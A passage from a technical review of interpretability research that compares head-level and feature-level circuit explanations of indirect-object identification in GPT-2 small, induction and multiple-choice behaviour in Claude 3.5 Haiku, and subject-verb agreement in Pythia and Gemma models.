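| "Mary" twice | 2.12 | 2.72 |
| "Mary" three times | 1.23 | 3.17 |

The circuit should have failed, but it did better than the full model because of how the test isolates it. The test replaces everything outside the circuit with averages, including the paths that would carry information about the second "Mary" to the Duplicate Token and Induction heads. Only the repetition of "John" reaches these heads, so the S-Inhibition heads always suppress "John", the wrong answer. In the full model, head 8.6 splits its attention between the second "Mary" and the second "John".

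When Nainani and colleagues searched for new circuits on these prompts, they found all the original heads again, with edge overlaps of 92% and 85%. The list of heads therefore generalizes to these prompts better than the three-step algorithm, which doesn't explain why the full model still gives "Mary" the higher score.

### The position signal

The S-Inhibition heads could steer attention away from "John" in two ways. They could carry the name itself, or they could carry its position. Wang and colleagues separated the two by patching in these heads' outputs from altered prompts, in which the name, the position or both were wrong. A simple formula fitted the results, with an average error of 7% of the original logit difference:

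$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\, S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\, S_{\text{tok}}$$

Here $S_{\text{pos}}$ is 1 if the position information is correct and −1 if it points to the other name. $S_{\text{tok}}$ is 1 for the correct repeated name, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for the other name in the prompt. Position matters more than twice as much as the name itself. With the wrong position and the right name, the measured logit difference was −0.99, so the model preferred "John".

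It wasn't clear what "position" meant. Adding text at the start of the prompt left the logit difference almost unchanged (3.57 instead of 3.56), so it couldn't be the absolute position. Wang and colleagues expected it to be mostly the distance between the two occurrences of "John", but left the question open. Their main test, swapping the first two names, could not show whether they were right, because a swap changes that distance and also moves "John" to the other side of "and".

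### Which layers the SAEs preserved

In 2024, researchers returned to this question with SAEs trained on the concatenated head outputs of each attention layer. Before looking at any features, they replaced each layer's attention output with its SAE reconstruction and checked whether GPT-2 small could still do the task. They measured the logit difference and the KL divergence, which shows how far the whole output distribution moved.

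| Layers | Circuit heads in these layers | Effect of using the reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Two Duplicate Token heads | Logit difference drops |
| 1 to 6 | Previous Token, Induction, one Duplicate Token head | Logit difference stays near the original |
| 7 and 8 | S-Inhibition | Logit difference drops |
| 9 to 11 | All three kinds of Name Mover | Logit difference rises, but KL divergence is relatively high |

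The KL divergence suggests that the reconstructions in layers 9 to 11 damage the output, even though the increase in logit difference looks like an improvement. The researchers suspected that these SAEs lacked features for the Negative Name Movers, which would raise the logit difference by removing the effect of heads that normally lower it, but they did not test this.

These errors ruled out an end-to-end feature circuit. The SAEs reconstructed the middle layers well enough to show how the model detects a repeated name, but they poorly reconstructed the outputs of the S-Inhibition and Name Mover heads, which turn that information into an answer. The researchers guessed that middle layers use general features, such as "this token is a duplicate", while late layers need a separate feature for each name. Any one name is rare in ordinary text, so an SAE has few examples from which to learn its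 feature.

### Before or after "and"

The SAE for layer 5, which contains three of the Induction heads, was one of the reliable ones. Over 100 prompts, hundreds of its features were active at the second "John" at least once. The researchers set each feature to zero in turn, and only three of these changes lowered the average logit difference by more than 0.2. Removing the SAE's error term had little effect by comparison.

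Two of these features matter on answer-second prompts and appear to respond to a repeated name whose first mention came before "and". The third matters on answer-first prompts and appears to respond to a repeated name whose first mention came after "and". Path patching into the values of the S-Inhibition heads identified the same three features.

All three come mainly from head 5.5, which attends to the token after the first "John" in both name orders. That token is "and" in "John and Mary went" but "went" in "Mary and John went", so the head can carry different information in the two cases, even though a component-level circuit represents both with one node.

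This suggested that the position signal represents whether the name came before or after "and". To test this without the SAEs, the researchers made a second set of prompts with different names, extra text at the start and more text between the two occurrences of the repeated name. The only relevant property they kept was which side of "and" that name was on. They took the attention outputs of layers 5 and 6 at the repeated name and inserted them into the model's runs on the original prompts. This preserved about 93% of the logit difference, on a scale where setting those outputs to zero gives 0%.

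Next, they changed only "and" to "alongside". This preserved just 43%, even though the names, their order and the distances stayed the same. Five other substitutes for "and" had similar effects.

The first test makes it very unlikely that the signal is mostly absolute position or distance. The second shows that being the first or second name isn't enough. The researchers concluded that only the side of "and" determines the signal, which is slightly too strong. The 43% may remain because "alongside" has some of the same effect as "and", or because the model also uses more general information about order.

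They also traced how later heads use these features. They examined how layer 5, acting through S-Inhibition head 8.6, affects Name Mover head 9.9's attention to the second name in the prompt. They split this part of the attention score into contributions from pairs of features. Eight pairs explained 62% of its variance over 100 prompts, while the terms involving SAE errors explained about 15%.

On answer-first prompts, these pairs lower attention to the second name, "John", as the label "S-Inhibition" implies. On answer-second prompts, the second name is "Mary", and the pairs raise attention to it, so head 8.6 sometimes helps by promoting the correct name directly. The component-level circuit correctly includes the edge from 8.6 to 9.9, but "S-Inhibition" describes only one of the edge's two effects.

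### A feature graph for each order

At about the same time, Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, studied one answer-first and one answer-second prompt in GPT-2 small. They used transcoders for the MLP blocks and SAEs for the attention outputs, so their graphs have nodes after every attention layer. They also had a way around frozen attention:

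1. Hold the attention patterns fixed and trace the answer's logit back through the features.
2. Pick the heads that matter most and split their attention scores into pairs of features.
3. Trace those features back in the same way, repeating if necessary.

They removed the error nodes and then pruned the graph during the backward pass. As soon as a node's contribution fell below a threshold, they cut it, so that no credit could reach earlier nodes through it. On 20 IOI prompts, this kept more of the answer's logit than pruning to the same graph size after the backward pass.

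Ge and colleagues report that their feature circuits closely agree with the component-level one. They matched four groups of features to heads:

| Features | Heads they matched | Of these, in Wang and colleagues' circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Name Mover | 9.6, 9.9 | 9.6, 9.9 |
| Association | 7.3, 7.6, 8.10 | 7.3, 8.10 |
| Induction | 5.5, 6.9 | 5.5, 6.9 |
| Preceding | 2.2, 3.2, 4.1 | 2.2 |

Seven of the ten heads are in the original circuit, or eight if "4.1" is a misprint for 4.11. The agreement is good on the types of heads but weaker on the individual heads. The list leaves out 8.6, the S-Inhibition head that stands out most in several other studies. However, Ge and colleagues list only the heads they considered pivotal, so a head missing from the list may still have had an effect in their graphs.

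The model uses similar heads but very different features on the two prompts. On the answer-second prompt, "Mary" activates a feature for an entity that follows "and". The second "John" activates an induction feature that promotes "and" as the next token. The next word is actually "gave", but the feature is still useful. At the last token, an association feature picks up this information, and the Name Movers attend to the entity that follows "and".

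In the answer-first prompt, "Mary" comes before "and", so it doesn't activate such a feature. It activates a feature for people or things likely to be the main topic, and the association feature at the last token retrieves that instead.

This also helps explain why the model uses the output of induction heads to locate a name, which puzzled Wang and colleagues because these heads normally predict that a sequence will repeat. The output can serve both purposes if it is information about the word next to the first "John".

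One prompt per order is very little evidence for a general difference, and Ge and colleagues did not change these features in the model to see whether its answer changed. However, the study of attention-output SAEs strengthens the case because it found the role of "and" independently, with different dictionaries, and then confirmed it by intervention.

### Checking features against known variables

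*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* starts from the variables that the circuit should use and asks how well SAE features represent them. The variables are the answer, the repeated name and the order of the two names. The researchers first built a supervised dictionary for each place in the circuit. The feature for "Mary is the answer" is the average activation over all prompts where that is true, minus the average over all prompts. Any activation is then roughly

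$$a \approx \bar{a} + u_{\text{answer}} + u_{\text{repeated}} + u_{\text{order}}$$

where $\bar{a}$ is the overall average. To change the answer from "Mary" to "Anna", one subtracts one vector and adds another. The researchers compared each edit with the result of patching in the activation from a real prompt with the new value. The model's predictions agreed more than 80% of the time. This is weak evidence for the repeated name, where the predictions often agreed with no edit at all, but good evidence that the answer and the order are present as simple directions.

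They then trained ordinary SAEs on the same activations, one set using only IOI prompts and another using general web text. Both had many readable features that matched the known roles of the heads. Using the features to control the model was harder:

- **SAEs trained on IOI prompts** could change the order by editing two to six features, but were much less effective at changing the answer. In the queries of the Name Movers, they failed to change the repeated name.
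- **SAEs trained on web text** often needed 32 or more edits to have a clear effect, which sometimes meant replacing nearly everything the SAE had reconstructed. They did about as well as SAEs trained on IOI prompts with random, fixed feature directions.

The researchers did not tune their SAEs extensively, so better ones may exist. The editing test is also much more demanding than the one that found the "and" features. Editing a variable successfully requires finding all the features that carry it, in every head of a class at once, whereas lowering a logit difference of about 3.5 by 0.2 shows only that a feature has some effect.

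Removing either the answer or the repeated name from the queries of Name Mover 10.0 changes the logit difference by about 0.5. SAEs trained on IOI prompts found features for many individual answers but few for individual repeated names, across a wide range of dictionary sizes and sparsity penalties. The supervised features for answers are slightly larger, and the researchers think this is enough for an SAE to learn them and neglect those for repeated names. They call this feature occlusion and reproduced it in a toy model. A graph made from such an SAE would leave out something the head uses, and the reconstruction might still look good.

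The other problem, over-splitting, affects the order of the names. This variable has only two values, but the SAEs often split it into many features with no clear meaning. Someone counting nodes would therefore overestimate the mechanism's complexity. The supervised dictionary can't show whether the variable is the order of the names or which side of "and" a name is on, because the two always go together in Wang and colleagues' templates.

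### Signals between heads

In *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, Franco and Crovella (2024) found finer detail than whole heads without training a dictionary. They split each head's attention scores into 64 terms, one for each pair of singular vectors of the head's query-key matrix. Many of these terms cancel out, so they discarded the largest set whose sum was zero or less. This typically left 20 or fewer terms, and often just two or three. They then measured how strongly each earlier head wrote in the directions of the remaining terms.

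With all 64 terms, many heads seemed to feed Name Movers 9.9 and 10.0, and the known connections did not stand out. After filtering, S-Inhibition head 8.6 stood out for both Name Movers, and S-Inhibition heads 7.3 and 7.9 also stood out for 9.9.

Franco and Crovella traced back from the three Name Movers on 256 prompts. The heads on the most frequent edges matched Wang and colleagues' circuit with a recall of 0.69 and a precision of 0.52, so nearly half of these heads were not in the original circuit. One of the new heads, 2.8, attends to the verb (such as "gave") and feeds both Previous Token head 4.11 and S-Inhibition head 8.6. Another, 4.3, attends to the preposition at the end of the prompt and the word before it. They also found that heads very early in the model add the information at "Mary" that the Name Movers later respond to. Wang and colleagues had not traced that side of the connection.

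To test the edges, Franco and Crovella removed or doubled only the part of a head's output that the later head used. Removing it made the model worse at the task for almost all the edges they tested, and doubling it made the model better. These interventions changed the residual stream very little, with the cosine similarity before and after usually above 0.999. The extra heads are therefore unlikely to be just noise. However, the method ignores MLP blocks and follows only heads that give more than half their attention to one token.

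### Same heads, different signals

In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) improved the method and used it to compare circuits from individual prompts. A signal here is what one earlier component writes along one singular direction. For each attention decision, they removed signals one at a time, strongest first, until the head no longer attended to the token. Unlike the earlier version, this accounts for tokens competing for a head's attention.

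They measured how much the circuits for different prompts overlapped and grouped similar circuits. The GPT-2 circuits fell into two clear groups, depending on whether the answer was the first or second name in the prompt. The template's wording made no clear difference. In Pythia-160M, the circuits grouped by wording instead.

Most signals were similar in the two GPT-2 groups, but those into the query of Name Mover 9.9 pointed in roughly opposite directions. A language model described the signals from the texts where they were strongest. In an answer-second prompt with "Jack and Kelly", four heads marked "Kelly" with a signal described as "second item in a parallel pair". Head 8.6 wrote the same signal at the last token, and head 9.9 attended from there to "Kelly". In an answer-first prompt, the important signals were described more vaguely, as related to parallel or repeated structure.

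The descriptions are only suggestive, because 63% of the GPT-2 signals had one that passed a statistical test, and another language model judged the descriptions. But the answer-second result closely matches the "and" features found with SAEs and involves the same pair of heads, 8.6 and 9.9. The signals come from GPT-2's own weights and activations, so the match makes it unlikely that the difference between the two orders is an artefact of the SAEs.

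### Testing the connections in a linear graph

Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, checked the component-level edges with a different kind of graph. They held attention patterns and MLP activations at their recorded values, then passed credit for the answer backwards through whole heads and MLP blocks. They split the credit at each head equally between queries, keys and values, so the graph still includes what influences where the head attends, even though its attention pattern is fixed.

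On 100 IOI prompts, they ranked the earlier heads that feed each class, leaving out layer 0. The table gives the median rank of the best-placed head from the expected class and how often the trace found one:

| Connection | Median rank | Found |
|---|---|---|
| S-Inhibition to Name Mover queries | 1 | 100% |
| S-Inhibition to Name Mover keys | 10 | 48% |
| Duplicate Token to S-Inhibition values | 1 | 95% |
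| Induction to S-Inhibition values | 2 | 96% |
| Previous Token to Induction keys | 3 | 98% |

Wang and colleagues claimed all of these connections except the one in the second row. That row shows that the method detects which input the S-Inhibition heads affect and doesn't just rank them highly everywhere.

Leaving out layer 0 helps these results, because the S-Inhibition heads drop to third place for Name Mover queries when it is included. Chen and colleagues also compared the IOI prompts with matched prompts that have three different names, so no name is repeated. Duplicate Token head 3.0's share of the credit into the S-Inhibition heads fell from 4.4% to 0.2%, and Induction head 5.5's fell from 3.0% to 0.3%. Head 0.1 is also a Duplicate Token head, but its share rose from 10.8% to 14.7%. It contributes a lot whether or not a name is repeated, so its contribution on a single prompt is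 poor evidence that it detects repetition. The same caution applies to attribution graphs, which also measure contributions relative to zero.

### What the feature accounts confirm and miss

All of these comparisons with the component-level circuit use the original GPT-2 small, and their prompts have the same basic form. The number of prompts and the measurements differ:

| Account | IOI prompts | How it scores a part |
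|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Many, from 15 templates | Change in logit difference when patched from prompts with three names |
| Attention-output SAEs | 100 for the main tests | Change in logit difference when set to zero |
| Ge and colleagues | Two for the main graphs | Contribution to the answer's logit or to an attention score |
| Franco and Crovella | 256 | Contribution to attention scores |
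| Franco and colleagues | One per circuit, then compared | Effect on a head's attention when removed |
| Chen and colleagues | 100 | Share of the credit for the answer |

The feature accounts, from both SAE studies and dictionary-free methods, confirm the core of the component-level circuit. Induction head 5.5 supplies information about the repeated name, S-Inhibition heads carry it to the last token, and Name Movers use it to determine where they attend.

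The position variable needs the most revision. Wang and colleagues were right that it matters more than the name itself, but in GPT-2 it mostly encodes which side of "and" the repeated name was on. It also works differently in the two orders, sometimes suppressing the wrong name and sometimes promoting the right one. Averaging over both orders hides this difference because the same heads are involved in both.

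The feature accounts reveal little about the Negative and Backup Name Movers, which make up ten of the 26 heads. The methods explain much of this gap. Ge and colleagues cut every node whose contribution is below a positive threshold, which removes anything that lowers the answer's logit. Franco and Crovella start from the three Name Movers, so their trace can't reach the other heads in layer 10 or any in layer 11, which include eight of the ten. The attention-output SAEs were unreliable in all the layers that contain these heads. Backup heads are also hard to find in any intact run, since most of their effect appears only after the Name Movers fail.

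MLP blocks remain the least understood part of both the component circuit and the feature graph. GPT-2 small can't do the task without the MLP blocks after the first, but Wang and colleagues did not trace what those blocks contribute. Ge and colleagues' transcoders provide nodes for MLP blocks, but only on two prompts, and nobody has tested whether those nodes explain why the model fails without the blocks.

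## Induction, antonyms and multiple choice in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Frozen attention hides the main step of the IOI task in GPT-2 small, and it causes the same problem in Anthropic's much larger Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku continues with "Sally". The original transcoder graph for this prompt has a strong edge from "Sally" features at the first mention of the name to the output "Sally". This means the model predicted "Sally" because it attended to the earlier "Sally". Kamath and colleagues don't consider this a useful explanation, because it doesn't show why the model attended to that token and not another.

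Researchers have worked out the missing step for several prompts in Haiku. The component-level accounts of the same behaviours come from studies of other models, which used different prompts and metrics. We can therefore compare the kinds of mechanism found at each level, but not the lists of heads.

### The two-head account

Repeating what followed a word last time is called induction. Elhage and colleagues explained it in small models with two attention layers and no MLP blocks. On the Aunt Sally prompt, their account would go like this:

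1. At "Sally", a previous-token head in the first layer attends to the token before it. The head writes into the stream at "Sally" that the previous token was "Aunt".
2. At the second "Aunt", an induction head in the second layer compares the current token with these records. It finds a match at "Sally", attends there and copies "Sally" to the output.

An attribution graph with frozen attention shows the copying but not the match that led to it. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson et al., 2022) linked the pairs of attention heads that do this matching and copying to larger models' ability to learn from examples in the prompt.

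The two-head account is too simple even for some small models. The Alignment Forum post *Causal Scrubbing Results on Induction Heads* tested it by replacing the values it treats as irrelevant with values from other inputs. An account much like Olsson and colleagues' explained only 35% of the loss (the model's prediction error), while a somewhat broader one explained 89%. The induction heads also used information that reached them by other paths. Several routes to "Sally" in a feature account of Haiku would therefore not necessarily conflict with the component-level evidence.

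### Splitting an attention score into features

QK attribution explains a head's attention score in terms of features. It starts from an SAE's description of the residual stream at the query token, $x_q$, and at the key token, $x_k$:

$$x_q = \sum_i f_i\, v_i + b + \epsilon_q, \qquad x_k = \sum_j g_j\, v_j + b + \epsilon_k$$

Here $f_i$ and $g_j$ are feature activations, the $v$ vectors are feature directions, $b$ is the bias and the $\epsilon$ terms are errors. Before the softmax, and leaving aside a constant scale factor, the head's score is

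$$s = x_q^{\top}\, W_{QK}\, x_k, \qquad W_{QK} = W_Q^{\top} W_K$$

The score is bilinear, which means that it is linear in $x_q$ if $x_k$ stays fixed, and the other way round. Substituting the two sums and multiplying out gives

$$\begin{aligned} s = {} & \sum_{i,j} f_i\, g_j\, \left(v_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, v_j\right) + \sum_i f_i\, v_i^{\top} W_{QK}\,(b + \epsilon_k) \\ & + \sum_j g_j\,(b + \epsilon_q)^{\top} W_{QK}\, v_j + (b + \epsilon_q)^{\top} W_{QK}\,(b + \epsilon_k) \end{aligned}$$

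The first sum has one term for every pair of features. If a query feature has activation 2, a key feature has activation 3 and their weight product is 0.5, the pair adds 3 to the score. The remaining terms pair features with biases and errors, or biases and errors with each other. All the terms add up to the exact score, and Kamath and colleagues list them by size.

If the model normalises the residual stream before computing queries and keys, the feature vectors must first pass through a linear version of that step. Many models also use rotary position embeddings, which rotate queries and keys according to their positions. In those models, part of the score depends on position information that is not in the residual stream, so no feature can account for that part.

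QK attribution applies to one head and one pair of tokens at a time. Head loadings show which heads to examine. Kamath and colleagues computed these loadings on their SAE graphs, so their results don't simply add detail to the earlier transcoder graph.

### Why Haiku attends to "Sally"

A small set of heads carries the edges from "Sally" to the second "Aunt". Their attention scores combine a heuristic that favours any name with one that favours names of aunts and uncles.

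To test this, Kamath and colleagues chose the heads with high loadings, roughly 3–10% of the model's heads. They scaled the "name of aunt/uncle" features at "Sally" only as inputs to these heads' attention scores, leaving what the heads copied from "Sally" unchanged. When they removed the features in this way, Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names instead.

Kamath and colleagues suspect that such a simple behaviour involves so many heads because, when one head stops attending to "Sally", a later head starts to do so, much as the Backup Name Movers take over in GPT-2 small. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, they needed fewer than half as many heads for the same effect. A circuit can therefore look smaller when tested with frozen attention than when attention is free to change.

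Kamath and colleagues also looked at how the "Sally" token receives the information that it is an aunt's name. Many edges run from the first "Aunt" to "Sally", and most link an "Aunt" feature to a feature for "the last token was Aunt". Nearly all the strong edges pass through the same heads, which is consistent with the previous-token head in the two-head account. But these heads' attention comes mostly from a match between "first name" features in the query and features in the key for titles that precede names, such as "Aunt" or "Mr." A head that always attends one token back wouldn't need this match. They did not study the role of position, however, so their results don't show how much the heads' attention depends on it.

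A variant of the prompt brings the two levels closer together. If the aunt is "Mary Sue" and the prompt ends with "Aunt Mary", Haiku says "Sue". The main contributions to the attention score are:

| | Key: "token after Mary" | Key: "name of aunt/uncle" |
|---|---|---|
| **Query: "Mary"** | Strong | Weak |
| **Query: "name of aunt/uncle"** | Weak | Strong |

The top-left cell is the match that the two-head account describes. The bottom-right cell is an additional match on meaning, and the weak cells show that the two matches work independently. The query's bias also interacts with general name features, so these heads tend to attend to names whatever the current token is.

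Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) found more cases of this kind with a later tool for studying heads. In *HeadVis*, they describe a head in Haiku that matches sounds in poetry. From "gleam" at the end of a line, it attends to the line break after "dream" and copies it. Its query has a feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line, and its key has one for a line break after an "ee" sound. The head copies the same thing as an ordinary induction head and differs only in how it finds a match. Elhage and colleagues' account still describes this head well if features replace tokens.

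### Antonyms

Haiku completes the French version of "The opposite of 'small' is" with "grand" ("big"). The original attribution graph had edges from "small" features to "large" features, but it couldn't show what reversed the meaning. The researchers who built it guessed that some attention heads turn a word into its opposite.

Heads like this exist in other models. The post *Antonym Heads Predict Semantic Opposites in Language Models* examined OV matrices in models of various sizes and architectures. It found heads that map "hot" to "cold" and "north" to "south".

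Kamath and colleagues found that a limited group of heads in Haiku carries the small-to-large edges. "Opposite" features in the query and "adjective" features in the key contribute to these heads' attention. Suppressing the "opposite" features made "grand" much less likely, and Haiku began to predict "petit" itself or near-synonyms such as "faible". Suppressing the "adjective" features had a similar but smaller effect.

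The two levels complement each other here, since the OV matrices explain the reversal and the features explain when the model uses it. But neither study shows both in one model, because Kamath and colleagues report attention interventions but no analysis of these heads' OV matrices.

### Multiple choice

In another prompt, Haiku must say when World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The original graph showed an edge from the token "B" to the answer "B", but again did not show how the model chose that answer.

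A fairly small group of heads carries this edge. "Correct answer" features in the key interact with the query's bias, so these heads always tend to attend to correct answers. The tendency is stronger when the query also has features for being about to answer a multiple-choice question.

Kamath and colleagues weakened the "correct answer" features in the keys on the tokens for option B and, in some tests, added them on the tokens for A or C. Haiku's answers changed in a way that supported the mechanism. The researchers were less successful in explaining how the model identifies the correct answer. The "correct answer" features receive input from features for 1945 as the end of the war and from features for "end of World War 2" in the question, but error nodes hide most of the input from other tokens.

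In 2023, researchers at DeepMind studied multiple choice at the component level in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla. They examined how the model gets from the correct answer to its letter. Using activation patching and related methods, they identified a small set of heads and MLP blocks that produce the output, including "correct letter" heads. For ordinary A-to-D labels, they could compress these heads' queries, keys and values into much smaller spaces without hurting performance. The queries and keys partly represented an item's place in a list, such as "second option". That representation explained only some of the heads' behaviour when the labels were randomised.

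In both models, a few heads select an option and help to output its letter. The features that guide the selection appear to differ, since Haiku's heads respond to correctness and Chinchilla's respond partly to list order. These features could be used in different steps of one process. Kamath and colleagues hypothesised that Haiku first attends to "1945", picks up the information that this is option B, and then attends to the letter itself. List order could help with that last step. But this is only a possibility, because the models and prompts differ and Kamath and colleagues did not report a test with randomised labels.

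The LessWrong post *Correct Answer Features Cannot Explain Multiple Choice* raises a more basic difficulty, using models from the Llama 3 family. Its experiments put the options either after the question or before it. Tokens can only attend backwards, so when the options come first, the activations at the option "1945" can't depend on the question, and the model has to find the answer another way. The post compares the heads with the largest direct effects on the answer, but acknowledges that a circuit based on "correct answer" features might use the same heads as the options-first circuit, in which case a list of heads couldn't distinguish the two. Haiku's prompt put the question first, and its "correct answer" features passed a causal test, so the objection limits how far that result generalises but doesn't contradict it.

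### Similar features, different heads

In one pair of prompts, the explanation depends mostly on which heads are involved. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow, and "No" when asked whether it is red. A "plausible properties of things" feature leads to the "Yes", and a "discordant statements" feature leads to the "No". Both features receive strong input from features at "banana", mostly general ones for nouns. These inputs differ a little between the prompts, but not in a way that explains the different answers.

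However, the edges pass through different heads, which Kamath and colleagues call concordance heads and discordance heads. A match between "yellow" and "banana" raises the attention score in the concordance heads and lowers it in the discordance heads, while the mismatch between "red" and "banana" does the opposite. A transcoder graph would not show this difference because it sums over heads.

On the "yellow" prompt, Kamath and colleagues weakened a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one in these heads' queries. The concordance heads then attended less to "banana" while the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed to "No". Scaling the output of a single head could also change the answer. Turning "No" into "Yes" with the concordance heads took more steering than turning "Yes" into "No" with the discordance heads, perhaps because several checks must succeed before the model accepts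 a statement.

The same heads help check whether 18 + 5 = 23, this time by matching "5" with a feature for numbers separated by intervals of five. Kamath and colleagues did not find clear evidence in either case that Haiku first works out the answer and then compares it with the one in the prompt.

The heads' weights also support this account, and this evidence doesn't depend on a dictionary. The eigenvalues of $W_{QK}$ tend to be positive in the concordance heads, so similar content at the two tokens tends to raise the attention score. In the discordance heads, they tend to be negative. Kamath and colleagues also note that edge attribution patching has found similar "consistency heads" in open models. Components and features agree more strongly here than in the other Haiku cases, although the component-level evidence again comes from other models.

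### The same heads on other text

A name like "concordance head" describes what a head does on the prompts where researchers studied it. Luger and colleagues checked how far such descriptions generalise by looking at Haiku's heads on ordinary text.

Luger and colleagues re-examined a head that selects the answer in multiple-choice questions. None of the examples where it was most active was a multiple-choice question. On other text, such as sentiment classification and dialogue, the head attends to content that the model has marked as relevant and copies information stored there. The features involved differ completely from one kind of text to another. But when they passed the "correct answer" feature through the head's key weights, the result was close to those for other features that mark relevant content, even though these features point in very different directions in the residual stream.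 Their best guess is that the head has a single general function, but they are unsure because they looked at only a handful of examples and have no precise description to test.

Another head has several functions. It helps measure the width of a line of text and links the pieces of long words and of years, which Haiku splits into "1" and the other three digits. QK attribution on individual years pairs a feature for "1" with one for the other three digits, which suggests a rule covering every year from 1000 to 1999. When Luger and colleagues varied the year, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986. A correct breakdown of one prompt is therefore not enough to identify the general rule, as with the greater-than graph for 1711.

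The tool can also trace a chain of two heads on the same text. One head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an apparently unrelated "a" in a passage about a trip to Zambia. QK attribution showed that a Zambian feature was active at "a". An earlier head had put it there after attending to the name of a Zambian charity. The later head tends to attend from a place to something that doesn't belong with it. In 98% of 185 sentences listing four cities from one country and one from another, it attended more from the first country's name to the foreign city than to any of the other four. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced attention to "a" from 0.87 to 0.08. The two heads are connected in the same way as in induction, and the head-level and feature-level descriptions come from the same model and passage.

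### Replacing attention with sparse units

Researchers can train a sparse substitute for an attention block, as they do with transcoders for MLP blocks, and explain it instead of the original heads. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced one called Lorsa. It learns to predict the block's output using thousands of small heads, here called units. Each unit reads one direction from the residual stream and writes one direction back.

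In Pythia-160M, about 6,000 units replace the 12 heads of a layer, and at most 64 are active at each token. Each unit moves simple information but uses a complex computation to determine where to attend. Its queries and keys have 64 dimensions, as in the original heads, because using fewer made the predictions much worse. Each group of 64 units shares one QK circuit.

One unit handles induction for the word "you". Its query responds to the current token, and its key responds to a "you" that followed an earlier copy of that token, such as "thank". This is the same matching as in the two-head account, but restricted to one word. The unit's output comes about equally from two original heads, 5.0 and 5.7, both of which contribute to induction when tested by path patching.

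He and colleagues counted how many original heads it takes to account for at least 90% of each unit. About half the units come mainly from one head, a quarter from two, and the rest from three or more. One head also contributes to many units, so units and heads rarely correspond one to one.

They also trained Lorsa and transcoders on a two-layer transformer, which gave sparse units for both attention and MLP blocks. They traced attention with Ge and colleagues' method, and the graph showed a clear induction circuit, including why the model attended where it did, which the Aunt Sally graph did not show. The model was too weak to show interesting behaviour involving transcoder features, so the result provides little evidence about circuits that combine attention with MLP computation. In larger models, early attempts to find Lorsa units that affect each other's queries or keys failed.

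Lorsa's attention patterns sometimes differ from the original model's, so an explanation of why a unit attends somewhere may not apply to any original head. He and colleagues found that Lorsa left 11.3% of the variance in the attention output unexplained when it learned its own QK weights, and 12.4% when they kept the original weights fixed. Luger and colleagues point out that general copying needs many output directions, so a dictionary whose units each write one direction has to split it into many units, such as induction for "you" and induction for last names. These units may be parts of a single behaviour.

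### Tools, and what they still miss

Several tools now include attention in the graph or break it down:

- **Complete Replacement Models**, which OpenMOSS's *Llamascopium* announced in February 2026, combine transcoders with Lorsa. By April, the website Neuronpedia could generate these graphs for Qwen3-1.7B, as Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026), in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, explain. Each Lorsa node comes with the query and key features that contribute most to its attention.
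- **HeadVis** has an open-source interface, with demonstrations for Gemma 3 1B and some of Haiku's heads.
- **Contrastive covariance**, a method from Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, splits the space shared by queries and keys into a few readable parts without listing every pair of SAE features.

QK attribution still doesn't explain how tokens compete for a head's attention. If there are only two tokens, with scores of 4 and 2, the softmax gives them about 88% and 12% of the attention. A pair of features that adds 3 to both scores could be the largest term in each score's breakdown without affecting these shares. In the Aunt Sally prompt, a general preference for names can help explain why a head attends to "Sally" instead of "visiting", but not why it would attend to "Sally" over another name.

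Kamath and colleagues can inspect the scores at every token, including the negative contributions, but they have no automatic way to find the ones that decided the result. A head could also follow a rule such as "attend to A if it is present, and otherwise to B" just by scoring A higher. Luger and colleagues point out that their analysis would miss this, because they examine one query and one key at a time.

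The Haiku graphs also lose linear edges through the MLP blocks, while Complete Replacement Models keep these edges by using transcoders there. Qwen3-1.7B has open weights, so researchers could run path patching on the same prompts and compare the heads directly, which the published work on Haiku doesn't allow.

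## Subject-verb agreement in Pythia and Llama models

An English verb has to agree with its subject, as in "the key is" and "the keys are". A model can't always choose the right verb form from the nearest noun. In "The keys to the cabinet", the nearest noun is singular, but the verb should be "are". Researchers have explained this behaviour with SAE features, attention heads and individual MLP neurons. Neurons are smaller than components but, unlike features, are part of the model itself. They matter for the wider comparison because early claims about how compact feature circuits are were based on comparing features with neurons.

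### Four kinds of sentence

Marks and colleagues adapted an existing dataset to test four kinds of sentence:

| Type | Example prompt | Correct verb | Wrong verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents | are | is |
| Within a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | like | likes |
| Across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | does | do |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | have | has |

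Each prompt is paired with one that differs only in the number of the verb's subject, such as "The parent" and "The parents". In the first two types, the subject is the last word of the prompt, so its number is available where the model predicts the verb. In the other two, the model has to carry the number past several other words.

Some of the studies below score models with logits and others with log-probabilities. The softmax divides by the same total for both verbs, so the total cancels:

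$$\log p_{\text{are}} - \log p_{\text{is}} = \ell_{\text{are}} - \ell_{\text{is}}$$

where $\ell$ is a logit. These metrics are therefore equivalent, but the models and many of the prompts differ.

### The sparse feature circuits

Marks and colleagues looked for circuits in the six-layer Pythia-70M and the 26-layer Gemma-2-2B. About 100 nodes accounted for most of the performance in Pythia and about 500 in Gemma. The performance scores exclude the first third of each circuit, because early features respond to particular words and the test sentences used different ones. Removing only a few nodes eliminated the model's performance.

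To get circuits small enough to label by hand, they raised the threshold until 86 nodes remained in Pythia and 223 in Gemma, for sentences with a relative clause before the verb. Both circuits have a faithfulness of 0.21, so the part that people have read and labelled explains only about a fifth of the behaviour. Its features fall into a few groups:

| Role of the features | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
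|---|---|---|
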